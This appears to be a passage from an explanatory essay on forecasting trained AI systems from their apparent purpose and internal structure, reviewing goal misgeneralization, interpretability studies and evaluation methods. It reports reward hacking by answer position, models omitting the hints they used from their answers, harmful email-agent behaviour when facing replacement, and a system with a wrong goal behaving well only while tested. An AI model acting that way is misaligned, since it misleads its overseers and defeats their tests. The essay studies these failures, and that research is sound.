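Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, a term they took from Rohin Shah. It occurs when a system earns little reward in a new situation because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. If the coin agent had fallen into the first pit, that would have been a capability failure. The researchers argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because an incompetent system causes accidents, while a capable system pursuing the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results.

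They also give a formal test, which comes close to writing the functional habit as Bayes' rule. Let τ be a path that the system takes, R a possible end and η(R) the probability of that end before anyone sees the path. Then

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over all the ends considered.

A second quantity, p_device(τ), is the probability of the path if the system is only a device that responds to whatever is in front of it, with no end in view. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device. The observer can then work out which end is likely from

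η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

The researchers tested this on paths they generated by rule in a small grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 for the paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in anything larger than a toy example.

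The second formula also shows why the training record alone could not have corrected the forecast. If getting the coin and running right make the same path equally probable in every training level, each level multiplies the odds between them by one, so the odds are unchanged even after 100,000 levels. The forecaster's belief about the coin came from elsewhere, most likely from knowing what coins are for in video games.

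Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that visited them in that order. It learned to follow the bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot too, losing points throughout. In another, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters attacked, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on short games, in which shields were nearly always useful. In longer games, it kept favoring shields after the monsters were gone.

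One of their cases is a language model whose prompt contained worked examples. In these, someone asked for the value of an expression with two unknown quantities, and the computer asked for those quantities before answering. When the researchers gave the model an expression with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question first. The examples were equally consistent with "find out what you need to know" and "ask, then answer."

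### Three things called a purpose

When people say what a system is for, they may mean what its designers wanted, what its training rewarded or what the system now pursues. Shah and colleagues call these, roughly, the ideal, design and revealed objectives. The distinction rarely matters for an alarm clock, but in a trained system any two of the three can differ.

Suppose designers want a clean room and reward a robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the camera. The reward fails to capture what the designers wanted, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification. The coin agent's designers rewarded it for getting the coin, which is what they wanted, but the agent learned to pursue something else. Both problems can occur at once.

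Langosco and colleagues point out that a developer who watches only the training reward will not notice the problem with the robot with the covered camera, even after the robot is in use, because its reward is very high. The coin agent's reward is low as soon as the coin moves, so a developer can detect its problem from the reward, but only in situations that training left out.

Each meaning of "purpose" supports a different forecast. A customer who has read an advertisement knows something about what the designers wanted, and someone who has seen the training setup knows what it rewarded. Neither has direct evidence of what the system will pursue in a new situation, which is what a forecaster needs.

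### Why the correct history gives the wrong forecast

It would be easy to dismiss the coin forecast as a careless one. But the functional explanation behind it, that the agent runs right to get the coin, meets both parts of Larry Wright's condition. They are the first two steps of the forecaster's reasoning:

1. In the training levels, running right gets the coin.
2. The agent runs right because running right got the coin, since nothing else earned any reward.
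3. So the agent runs right in order to get the coin.
4. Whatever does something in order to reach an end will do something else when the old way stops working.
5. So when the coin moves, the agent will go to wherever the coin is.

The first two steps are true, and the third follows from them by Wright's condition. The conclusion is false, so either Wright's condition or the fourth step must be wrong.

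It is better to reject the fourth step, because a feature can have a purpose in Wright's sense without being able to adjust when circumstances change. Fawns have spots in order to hide, for example, even though the spots don't adjust to new surroundings. One could instead reject the condition and insist that the agent never ran right in order to get the coin. But the spots have the same kind of history as the agent's behavior, so one would also have to deny that fawns have them in order to hide.

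In the coin experiment, the training could adjust, but the finished agent could not. When a few training levels had displaced coins, the same reward and learning method produced an agent that went to the coin. Equifinality therefore belonged to the process that made the agent, much as natural selection, over generations, produces other ways of hiding animals that live on bare ground. "It is for getting the coin" is a reasonable forecast of what more training would bring about, but a poor forecast of what a finished agent will do on its next level. A forecaster who uses it should first ask whether the system will still be learning when conditions change.

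Wright's defenders could correctly reply that once the coin has moved, running right no longer gets the coin, so the first half of the condition fails and the purpose lapses. But this doesn't help the forecaster, because the condition holds equally for the agent trained only with coins on the right and the agent also trained with displaced ones. Both do what they do because it got the coin, so this fact about their history can't distinguish them, even though they behave quite differently in a new level.

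"It runs right to reach the end of the level" misstates why training produced the behavior, since reaching the end earned nothing without the coin. Yet it predicts what the agent does far better than "it runs right to get the coin." Langosco and colleagues offer a human parallel. Evolution favored whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and it produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. People like rich food because eating it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it would be wrong to predict from this that they will lose interest in cake when it begins to harm them.

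Nobody has asked people to forecast the coin agent's behavior. But a coin at the right of 100,000 levels is a highly predictable pattern, so if Lombrozo and Carey's Explanation for Export is right, most adults would accept the functional explanation and apply it to new cases with some confidence.

### Game-playing agents since the coin experiment

Someone who already suspects the problem can easily add a few displaced coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a training method that would automatically find the levels that reveal the problem. Ordinary training maximizes the average score. If one level in 1,000 had a displaced coin, an agent that ignored coins would lose at most about 0.1% of its average score, so training would do little to correct it.

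The alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, on whatever mixture of levels makes that gap largest. An agent that runs past displaced coins has high regret on levels with displaced coins, so those levels dominate its training. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can still occur when training nearly maximizes the average score, but not when it nearly minimizes the worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, randomizing the levels did not prevent the problem. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy the theory recommends. The method can presumably only guard against differences that the level generator can produce.

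Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents pursue consistent goals outside their training distribution. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with another object. The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included a color or shapes that no agent had encountered in training.

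Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, such that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

When option A scores one point higher than the alternative, the agent chooses it about 73% of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half by guessing. So describing these agents by what they pursue predicts their choices well, provided the description is based on choices they have already made.

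Descriptions based on the agents' most recent training would have predicted their behavior less well. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and reversing the order of two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Shape also influenced the agents' choices more than color did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favored color, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. The description "it goes for things like the one it was trained to find" doesn't specify whether color or shape matters more, and two fairly similar kinds of network showed opposite preferences.

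Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. Their model simulates how the value of each color and shape rises or falls during training. It uses 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When fitted to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. It beat every alternative they tried, though a version that ignored the order of the stages came close. All of the agents ran in mazes and used one type of network, and each had a single training run, so nobody knows yet whether such a simple model would work for larger systems.

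### The same ambiguity in language models

In language models, the clearest evidence comes from experiments designed to produce the problem. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case closely resembling the coin example. The correct answer to every training question was option A, and the trained model chose answers by position, even on kinds of question it had never trained on. Someone who had watched it get every training question right would have taken it for a knowledgeable model.

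In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to respond to multiple-choice questions in one of two ways, with about equal probability. As "Alice", it answered questions with the label A correctly and refused questions with the label B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions with the label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions with the label B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The reward had made the model respond as Alice more often, so it also refused more of the questions with the label B.

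Their mathematical model shows what happens when several patterns of behavior, which they call policies, earn the same reward. Let w_i be the share of responses that come from policy i, r_i its average reward in training, and r̄ the average over all policies. In the model, each share depends on an underlying score η_i, and training changes the score at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄).

Policies that earn less than the best dwindle to nothing. For two policies i and j that both earn the highest reward, r*, it follows that

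d/dt log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄).

If i starts out more common than j, the right-hand side is positive until the worse policies have disappeared, so i's lead grows. When two goals fit the record equally well, training therefore strengthens whichever was more common before this stage began, regardless of which one the designers intended.

Barzdukas and colleagues also showed that continued training may not fix such problems. They built a model that treated questions labeled 2025, 2026 and 2027 differently. Training on the 2025 questions improved its performance on those but left it underperforming on the later ones, and further training on the 2026 questions did not improve its performance on the 2027 ones. The researchers planted this behavior deliberately and do not claim that natural failures look the same, but emergent misalignment shows that unplanned shifts also occur.

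*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a narp experiment on machines. The researchers trained two copies of a language model on the same chats, which expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Before the cheese training, one copy trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After the cheese training, the first copy consistently preferred more affordable items in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

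As with the narps, the examples were the same but the reasons differed, and the reasons changed what carried over. The parallel is loose, because the models received the explanations as a large body of extra training text, not as a single sentence about facts they already had. A forecaster could have told the two copies apart by reading the earlier documents, but not from the cheese chats alone. The researchers also used the method to reduce harmful behavior in tests where a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. Harmful responses fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another.

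### What the functional habit does well

Forecasting a system from its apparent purpose requires no access to its internals, which people outside the company that built it rarely have. It can also anticipate ways of reaching a goal that never appeared in training. The coin agent had presumably never met a wall it could run through, so a catalogue of its past moves would not have helped, but "it keeps going right" gave the correct forecast every time. The forecaster's mistake in this experiment was choosing the wrong goal, and the method worked very well once someone had identified the right one.

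Forecasting from apparent purpose matters most for harmful behavior. Someone who suspects that a system pursues a particular goal can ask what a capable system would do to reach it and guard against those actions before the system tries them.

Some systems may not have a goal simple enough to name. In *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, an online discussion, one of the researchers behind such examples agreed that the systems of the time did not usually pursue a wrong goal competently when put in odd situations. He expected competent pursuit of wrong goals to become more common as systems grew more general and competent. He said that language models in odd situations still looked competent in some respects but behaved too strangely for anyone to attribute a simple goal to them. The model that reached its goal square and kept picking up useless keys is a mild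 example of such strange behavior.

### Checking a purpose before relying on it

The failures suggest first listing the goals the system could have learned, by asking what else was true whenever it earned its reward. In CoinRun's original training, the coin was always to the right, near a wall and at the end of a level. The cheeses in the chats had prices as well as countries of origin. The next check is for training cases that separate these goals, since including such cases in even 2% of levels made a large difference to the coin agent. If there are none, the system's good record is no reason to prefer one goal over another.

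The next step is to work out what each rival explanation predicts, then test the system where those predictions differ. Suppose that a coin-seeking agent would get a displaced coin 95% of the time, an invented figure, and that an agent running right would get it 55.5% of the time, as the baseline agent did. One success multiplies the odds in favor of coin-seeking by 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7, and one miss multiplies them by 0.05/0.445, or about a ninth. A few successes are weak evidence, because an agent running right could also get them by luck, but ten in a row would raise the odds more than 200-fold. A test that such an agent could not pass by luck, such as a coin in a dead end on the left, would distinguish the explanations in fewer trials.

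Earlier stages of training belong on the list too, as Brown and Young's agents and the two cheese models show. Asking the system why it did something is a weaker check. *Measuring Reward Hacking* reports a 2026 study by Young of models that followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of those cases the model mentioned the hint in its working but not in its answer, and in 0.5% it mentioned the hint in its answer but not in its working.

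No list of rival goals is ever complete, and Langosco and colleagues concede that goals they did not think of might also explain their agents' behavior. A test can also mislead if the system recognizes it and behaves differently. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goal could behave well during a test if that served its goal.

It can be hard to test which of two purposes a trained system pursues. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an AI that learns to label computer code from a human engineer, whose training labels are always correct. This training fits two purposes, giving the correct label and giving the label the engineer would give. The two purposes call for different labels on code written to fool the engineer. To find out which one the system pursues, a tester needs such code and must know its correct label, which the engineer, by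 assumption, does not.

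## Forecasting a trained system from its internal structure

When no available test can distinguish between two purposes a system might have, a forecaster can examine its internal structure instead. A mechanistic forecaster identifies a structure there and expects anything that shares it to behave similarly. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much such a forecast can differ from one based on purpose.

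Suppose someone trains a neural network to output x² for any x between −3 and 3. The network is of the ReLU type (short for "rectified linear unit"), which means that its output consists of straight pieces joined at bends. Within the training range, the pieces are short and lie close to the curve, so the answers are nearly right. "It squares numbers" is a functional explanation of this success, and it forecasts an output of 36 at x = 6. Now suppose that the last piece runs straight from x = 2.5, where the output is 6.25, to x = 3, where it is 9. The slope of this piece is 5.5. If there is no bend beyond 3, the output at x = 6 will be

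9 + 5.5 × (6 − 3) = 25.5.

At x = 10, the two forecasts are 100 and 47.5.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the same curve to explain why such networks go wrong outside their training range. Training puts bends where the data require them, and beyond the last example there are no data, so the last piece simply continues. In a network with one layer of hidden units, a forecaster can work this out from the weights. The output is

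f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ),

where each term in the sum is one hidden unit. Each unit bends the output at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. To the right of every bend, the slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with a positive wᵢ.

Anyone who has the weights could also run the network at x = 6, but that would give the output for only that input. Knowing the slope lets them predict the output for every input past the last bend. This difference matters more for a language model, because its users can type far more inputs than anyone could test.

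### The same task with different parts

Two networks that learn the same curve but have different parts are a shared-function case. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks of 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, each with a different type of unit. All three fitted the curve almost exactly in that range and left it just outside, but in different ways. The ReLU network continued in a straight line. The sigmoid network, whose units level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

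The third network used GELU units, which are standard in Transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and nearly a sloped straight line on the other. The network's output grew without limit on both sides because 34 of its units faced one way and 30 the other. At x = 200 the output was about 1,100, while the square is 40,000. Of 15 such networks checked, 14 grew on both sides. The other flattened on one side because all its units faced the same way. Checking which way the units face gives the right forecast for all 15 networks, while reasoning from a single unit wrongly predicts that the 14 will flatten on one side.

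A ReLU network that learns |x|, the distance of x from zero, is a shared-mechanism case. Like a ReLU network trained to square numbers, it continues in straight lines outside its training range. Because |x| consists of two straight lines, the network stays accurate far outside that range, as long as the range includes the bend at zero. "It squares numbers" and "it gives the distance from zero" each describe their network well within its training range, but because both networks continue in straight lines, only the second description holds outside it.

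Knowing that a network is made of ReLU units isn't enough to make this forecast. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found that networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant output as the inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to networks with unbounded outputs that don't rescale their activations between layers.

### Two rules for the same brackets

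In the squaring example, the forecaster knows exactly how the structure produces the output. Nobody knows this for most trained networks, so it is useful to test whether partial knowledge of a network's internals also helps forecast its behavior. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 270 small Transformers to judge strings of brackets.

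Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. The counting rule accepts any string that has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string either followed both rules, like "(())", or broke both, like "((()". The rules give different results only for strings with equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, such as "())(", which a model using the counting rule accepts and a model using the nesting rule rejects.

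All 270 models judged at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Given 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, they behaved very differently:

- 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires.
- 28 models rejected at least 90% of the strings, which is close to the nesting rule. Only three models rejected them all.
- 18 models went by the first bracket, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejecting it otherwise.
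- The rest fell somewhere in between.

Two models with the same design could differ by more than 90 percentage points just because they started from different random weights or received the training strings in a different order. Their purpose doesn't distinguish them, since all 270 had the same task and nearly the same record. The coin agent's record was similarly consistent with both getting the coin and running right.

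### Attention patterns that track misplaced brackets

A Transformer contains components called attention heads. At each position in a string, a head divides a fixed amount of weight among the positions so far and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. Li and colleagues examined the weights at each string's end marker, where the model classifies the string.

They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. The string "())(()" has one:

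| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

A head tracks violations in a string if a single threshold separates them from all other positions, whether the violations fall above or below it. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions. They could find these heads without using any new strings, because familiar strings that break both rules can also contain violations.

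Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always puts more weight on violations. A sign-matching head puts more weight on violations if the last bracket is a violation, and on the other positions otherwise. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the nesting rule rejects it if and only if it contains a violation, while the counting rule accepts it either way. Li and colleagues therefore expected models with hierarchical heads to follow the nesting rule on new strings, and they mostly did. Models with one layer had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so lacking one was a much weaker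 sign of how a model would generalize than having one.

The 96% partly reflects the fact that many of these models tended towards nesting anyway. All the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, learned the nesting rule. It is better to compare models trained with the same settings. Wherever such models varied widely in behavior, the typical model without a hierarchical head scored no higher on nesting than the bottom quarter of those with one.

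### Looking inside or knowing the recipe

Someone could also forecast a model's rule from its training settings, without looking inside. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by fitting forecasts to some of the models and testing them on others. The score is the AUC, here the chance of ranking a nesting model above a model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Basis of the forecast | Test models trained with familiar settings | Test models trained with new settings |
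|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the amount of weight decay. When the forecaster had already seen models trained with the same settings, knowing the settings helped more than examining the model's internal structure. When the settings were new to the forecaster, knowing them barely helped, but examining the heads still did.

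In Joo, Yousif and Keil's terms, the training settings belong to an etiological explanation of the model and the heads to a constitutive one. Developers often change how they train their systems, so a forecaster who can see only the training settings may face the situation in the last row. But only six of the nine combinations of depth and weight decay produced both nesting and non-nesting models, so the figures for new settings come from few cases.

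Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger models, with about 19 million parameters each, that turned statements into questions. For example, a model had to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The training sentences fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb there. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces a question beginning with "Doesn't", and the second produces one beginning with "Does".

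In 59 of the 79 models, an early attention head consistently put more than a fifth of its weight on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote its question. These models tended to follow the main-clause rule on new sentences, and a forecast based on this pattern scored 0.76. All 79 models had the same training settings, so those settings could not have predicted which models would follow the rule.

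Li and colleagues call this a head that detects the main auxiliary. But in familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so the pattern fits a head that detects the first auxiliary equally well. The name alone would not justify the forecast, which is supported by the finding that models with the pattern behaved differently from those without it.

### Predictive and causal internals

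The heads allow forecasts, but this doesn't show that they produce the behavior. We can call a component predictive if a forecaster can use its presence or state to predict what the system will do, and causal if changing it changes what the system does. To test whether the heads were causal, Li and colleagues made heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removes any attention pattern, and then retested the models on the new inputs. They did this to every head in the bracket models, but only to the main-auxiliary heads in the question-forming models.

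| Type of head | Models that have it | Effect of removing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | Tend to follow the nesting rule | They follow it less |
| Sign-matching | Tend to follow the nesting rule | They follow it more |
| Main-auxiliary | Tend to follow the main-clause rule | No detectable change |

The presence of sign-matching heads thus predicts that a model follows the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves work against it. Similarly, a fever is a good sign of infection even though it helps the body fight it. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning the nesting rule or a component that malfunctions on new strings. They don't seem to be remnants of early training, since weight decay tends to remove remnants but made these heads more common.

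For the sign-matching comparison, the researchers sorted the heads by their behavior on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. When they sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings instead, removing the patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types. The results may differ because about a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on new ones. The heads a forecaster could have identified in advance were therefore more often causal than the table suggests.

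Either way, the question-forming models show that a component can be predictive of a behavior without having any detectable effect on it. The forecast is therefore more like using a feature to classify something. The head is a sign that a model belongs to the kind that learned a certain rule, and whatever led the model to the rule presumably also tended to produce the head. In Rehder's explanation of why kehoe ants are immobile in the cold, by contrast, the thick blood produces the immobility.

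Li and colleagues argue that such a forecast is useful whether or not the component is causal, and that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by how well it predicts behavior on unseen inputs. Geneticists, for example, learned from correlations that redheads respond differently to some painkillers. But a component that predicts behavior without causing it is reliable only while the correlation lasts. If a new training method produced sign-matching heads without the nesting rule, the forecast would fail, and researchers could not foresee this by examining the head.

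### What familiar inputs can hide

Causal tests on familiar inputs can also mislead a forecaster. Evening out the attention in the bracket models reduced their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed their behavior on new strings. Across the models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24, perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly moved. Still, someone who concluded that a component didn't matter because removing it changed nothing on familiar strings would often have been wrong about new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup components that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but are less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

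The 18 models that judged new strings by their first bracket are another example. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the bad ones and the models were at least 99% accurate. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer models seemed to go through a similar phase during training and then leave it. The researchers think the rule survives in a leftover part of the network, which something else overrides on familiar strings but not on new ones.

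A forecaster who listed only the structures the model needs for familiar tasks would omit this one. Records of the model's behavior earlier in training might have revealed it, just as the first stage of training helped explain what Brown and Young's maze agents preferred after the second stage.

### Checking a language model's answers from inside

Li and colleagues compared many models, but Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied only Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they used the model's causal internals, the parts of its activations that carry a step of the calculation, to try to predict which of its answers would be right.

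One task was to read that two people were working somewhere and that one of them decided to give something away, and then to name the other person. Earlier research had found that language models do this partly by computing a signal for the position of the right name, first or second. The method that Huang and colleagues call counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed this signal properly for a new prompt:

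1. Take a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly, such as one about Ann and Bob.
2. Run the new prompt and copy the part of its activations that holds the position signal.
3. Paste this part into the familiar prompt in place of the original signal.
4. See whether the model now gives the name that the new signal should pick out. If the signal should mean "second", the answer should be Bob.

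The researchers repeat this with several familiar prompts. The more often the pasted signal has the expected effect, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is right. The method uses no examples of wrong answers. A second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the signal's value and predicts a mistake when the reading is unclear.

They compared these methods with two common alternatives. One was the model's confidence, meaning the probability that it gave to its own answer. The other was a classifier trained to spot mistakes from activations at the end of the prompt, whether or not these activations play a causal role in the task. The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that leave the task the same. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the scores work as in the bracket experiments. These are five of the ten changes,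 with the best of the several confidence scores in each case:

| Task and change | Confidence | Activations at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the other person, with names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is within a range, in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Naming a city's country, after different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
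| Multiple-choice questions with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction not to recognize *Harry Potter*, with longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it performed consistently as the prompts became harder. In the task about cities, both worked examples in the prompt came from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and simulation and the best confidence-based method both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence-based method's score fell to 0.739, but simulation stayed at 0.931.

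Many parts of the network predicted mistakes on familiar prompts, but few still did on changed ones, and those few were mostly parts the model used in the task. On the price task, predictions from activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 for familiar prompts and 0.627 after the currency changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that only internals that contribute to the answer can reliably predict it.

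This seems to conflict with the result from the bracket models, but the two studies asked different questions. Huang and colleagues forecast when one model would be right, so it made sense to check whether the model had carried out the necessary steps. Li and colleagues forecast which of many models had learned a rule, and a by-product of learning the rule can reveal this just as well. Even in Huang and colleagues' study, some signals in early layers had strong effects on the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

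Their method also needs the new prompt itself, because the researchers run the model on it and copy part of its activations. The method is useful for flagging a doubtful answer when no one knows the right one, but it doesn't predict which kinds of prompt will cause trouble. The bracket forecasts were made from familiar strings alone, so they are closer to what someone needs before releasing a system.

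### A failure forecast from attention heads

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used internal structure to forecast a specific failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic. They studied how the model continues text with lines of limited width. To break lines correctly, it must estimate how many characters the current line already has and whether the next word will fit, because its input is a sequence of numbers that stand for pieces of text, not an image of the page.

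Some of the attention heads used in this count normally put their weight on the last line break, where the count should start. When the researchers examined the same heads on a wider range of text, they found that the weight sometimes went to the characters "@@" instead. These characters appear in records of code changes, where there can be a good reason to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. If the heads did the same thing in ordinary prose, inserting "@@" should disrupt the count even if the line stayed the same length.

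The researchers tested this on a passage where the next word, "aluminum", was just too long for the line. Before they inserted "@@", the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Afterward, the heads attended to those characters as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. The insertion also misled the model when the researchers asked it which of two lines was shorter.

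Any odd insertion might confuse a model, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of these were pairs used in code or to separate pieces of text. Pairs that drew more attention weight away from the line break in these heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

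The researchers forecast this failure because they knew what the heads do in another kind of text and expected them to do the same here, which is a shared-mechanism inference within a single system. The model's apparent purpose wouldn't have led to the same forecast, since someone who thinks the model is fitting words into lines would expect a pair of characters to matter only if it changed the length of the line. The researchers tested the 180 pairs in only one passage, so it isn't clear how often such characters would cause trouble in ordinary use.

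### What these forecasts require

The bracket models had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and even the question-forming models were tiny by current standards. Larger models have many more heads, and each head may have less effect. Li and colleagues expect this to make similar analysis harder.

They also knew what to look for, because they had designed the data to fit two rules. One was the nesting rule, so they could define a violation of it and search for heads that track violations. A forecaster studying a commercial system may have no list of candidate rules, the same problem that arose in listing the purposes a system might have learned. For simple tasks, Huang and colleagues could use mechanisms that earlier researchers had worked out. But for multiple-choice questions on many subjects, they knew only how a model selects an option, and on familiar prompts their methods did no better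 than the model's own confidence.

Finding a structure doesn't settle what it represents. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine translation data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A unit inside the model that responds to all these sentences could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and the two readings lead to different forecasts when a male nurse appears. The coin agent's behavior was ambiguous in the same way. Lee and colleagues also describe a real case in which researchers gave a model chat-formatted text and found an internal feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The straight pieces of a ReLU network avoid this problem because the forecaster can calculate their effect without deciding what they mean.

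Li and colleagues learned what their attention heads predict by testing hundreds of comparable models on the new inputs. Someone assessing a single large system has no such set of models to learn from. A forecaster can infer little from a sign-matching head until someone has seen how other models with such heads behave. The unfamiliar gene in the narp experiments was similarly uninformative, and mechanistic explanations there had only a weak effect on adults.

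Finding structure can also take a lot of researchers' time, as Gurnee and colleagues say of the geometric analysis behind their account. The analysis is fairly straightforward for quantities that researchers already know about, such as the number of characters in a line, but much harder for complex concepts. Their first attempt, which didn't use a map of the model's internal steps, made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Using a known structure can take a lot of computing power too. Counterfactual simulation runs the model several times for each answer it checks, and Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it needed too much computation.
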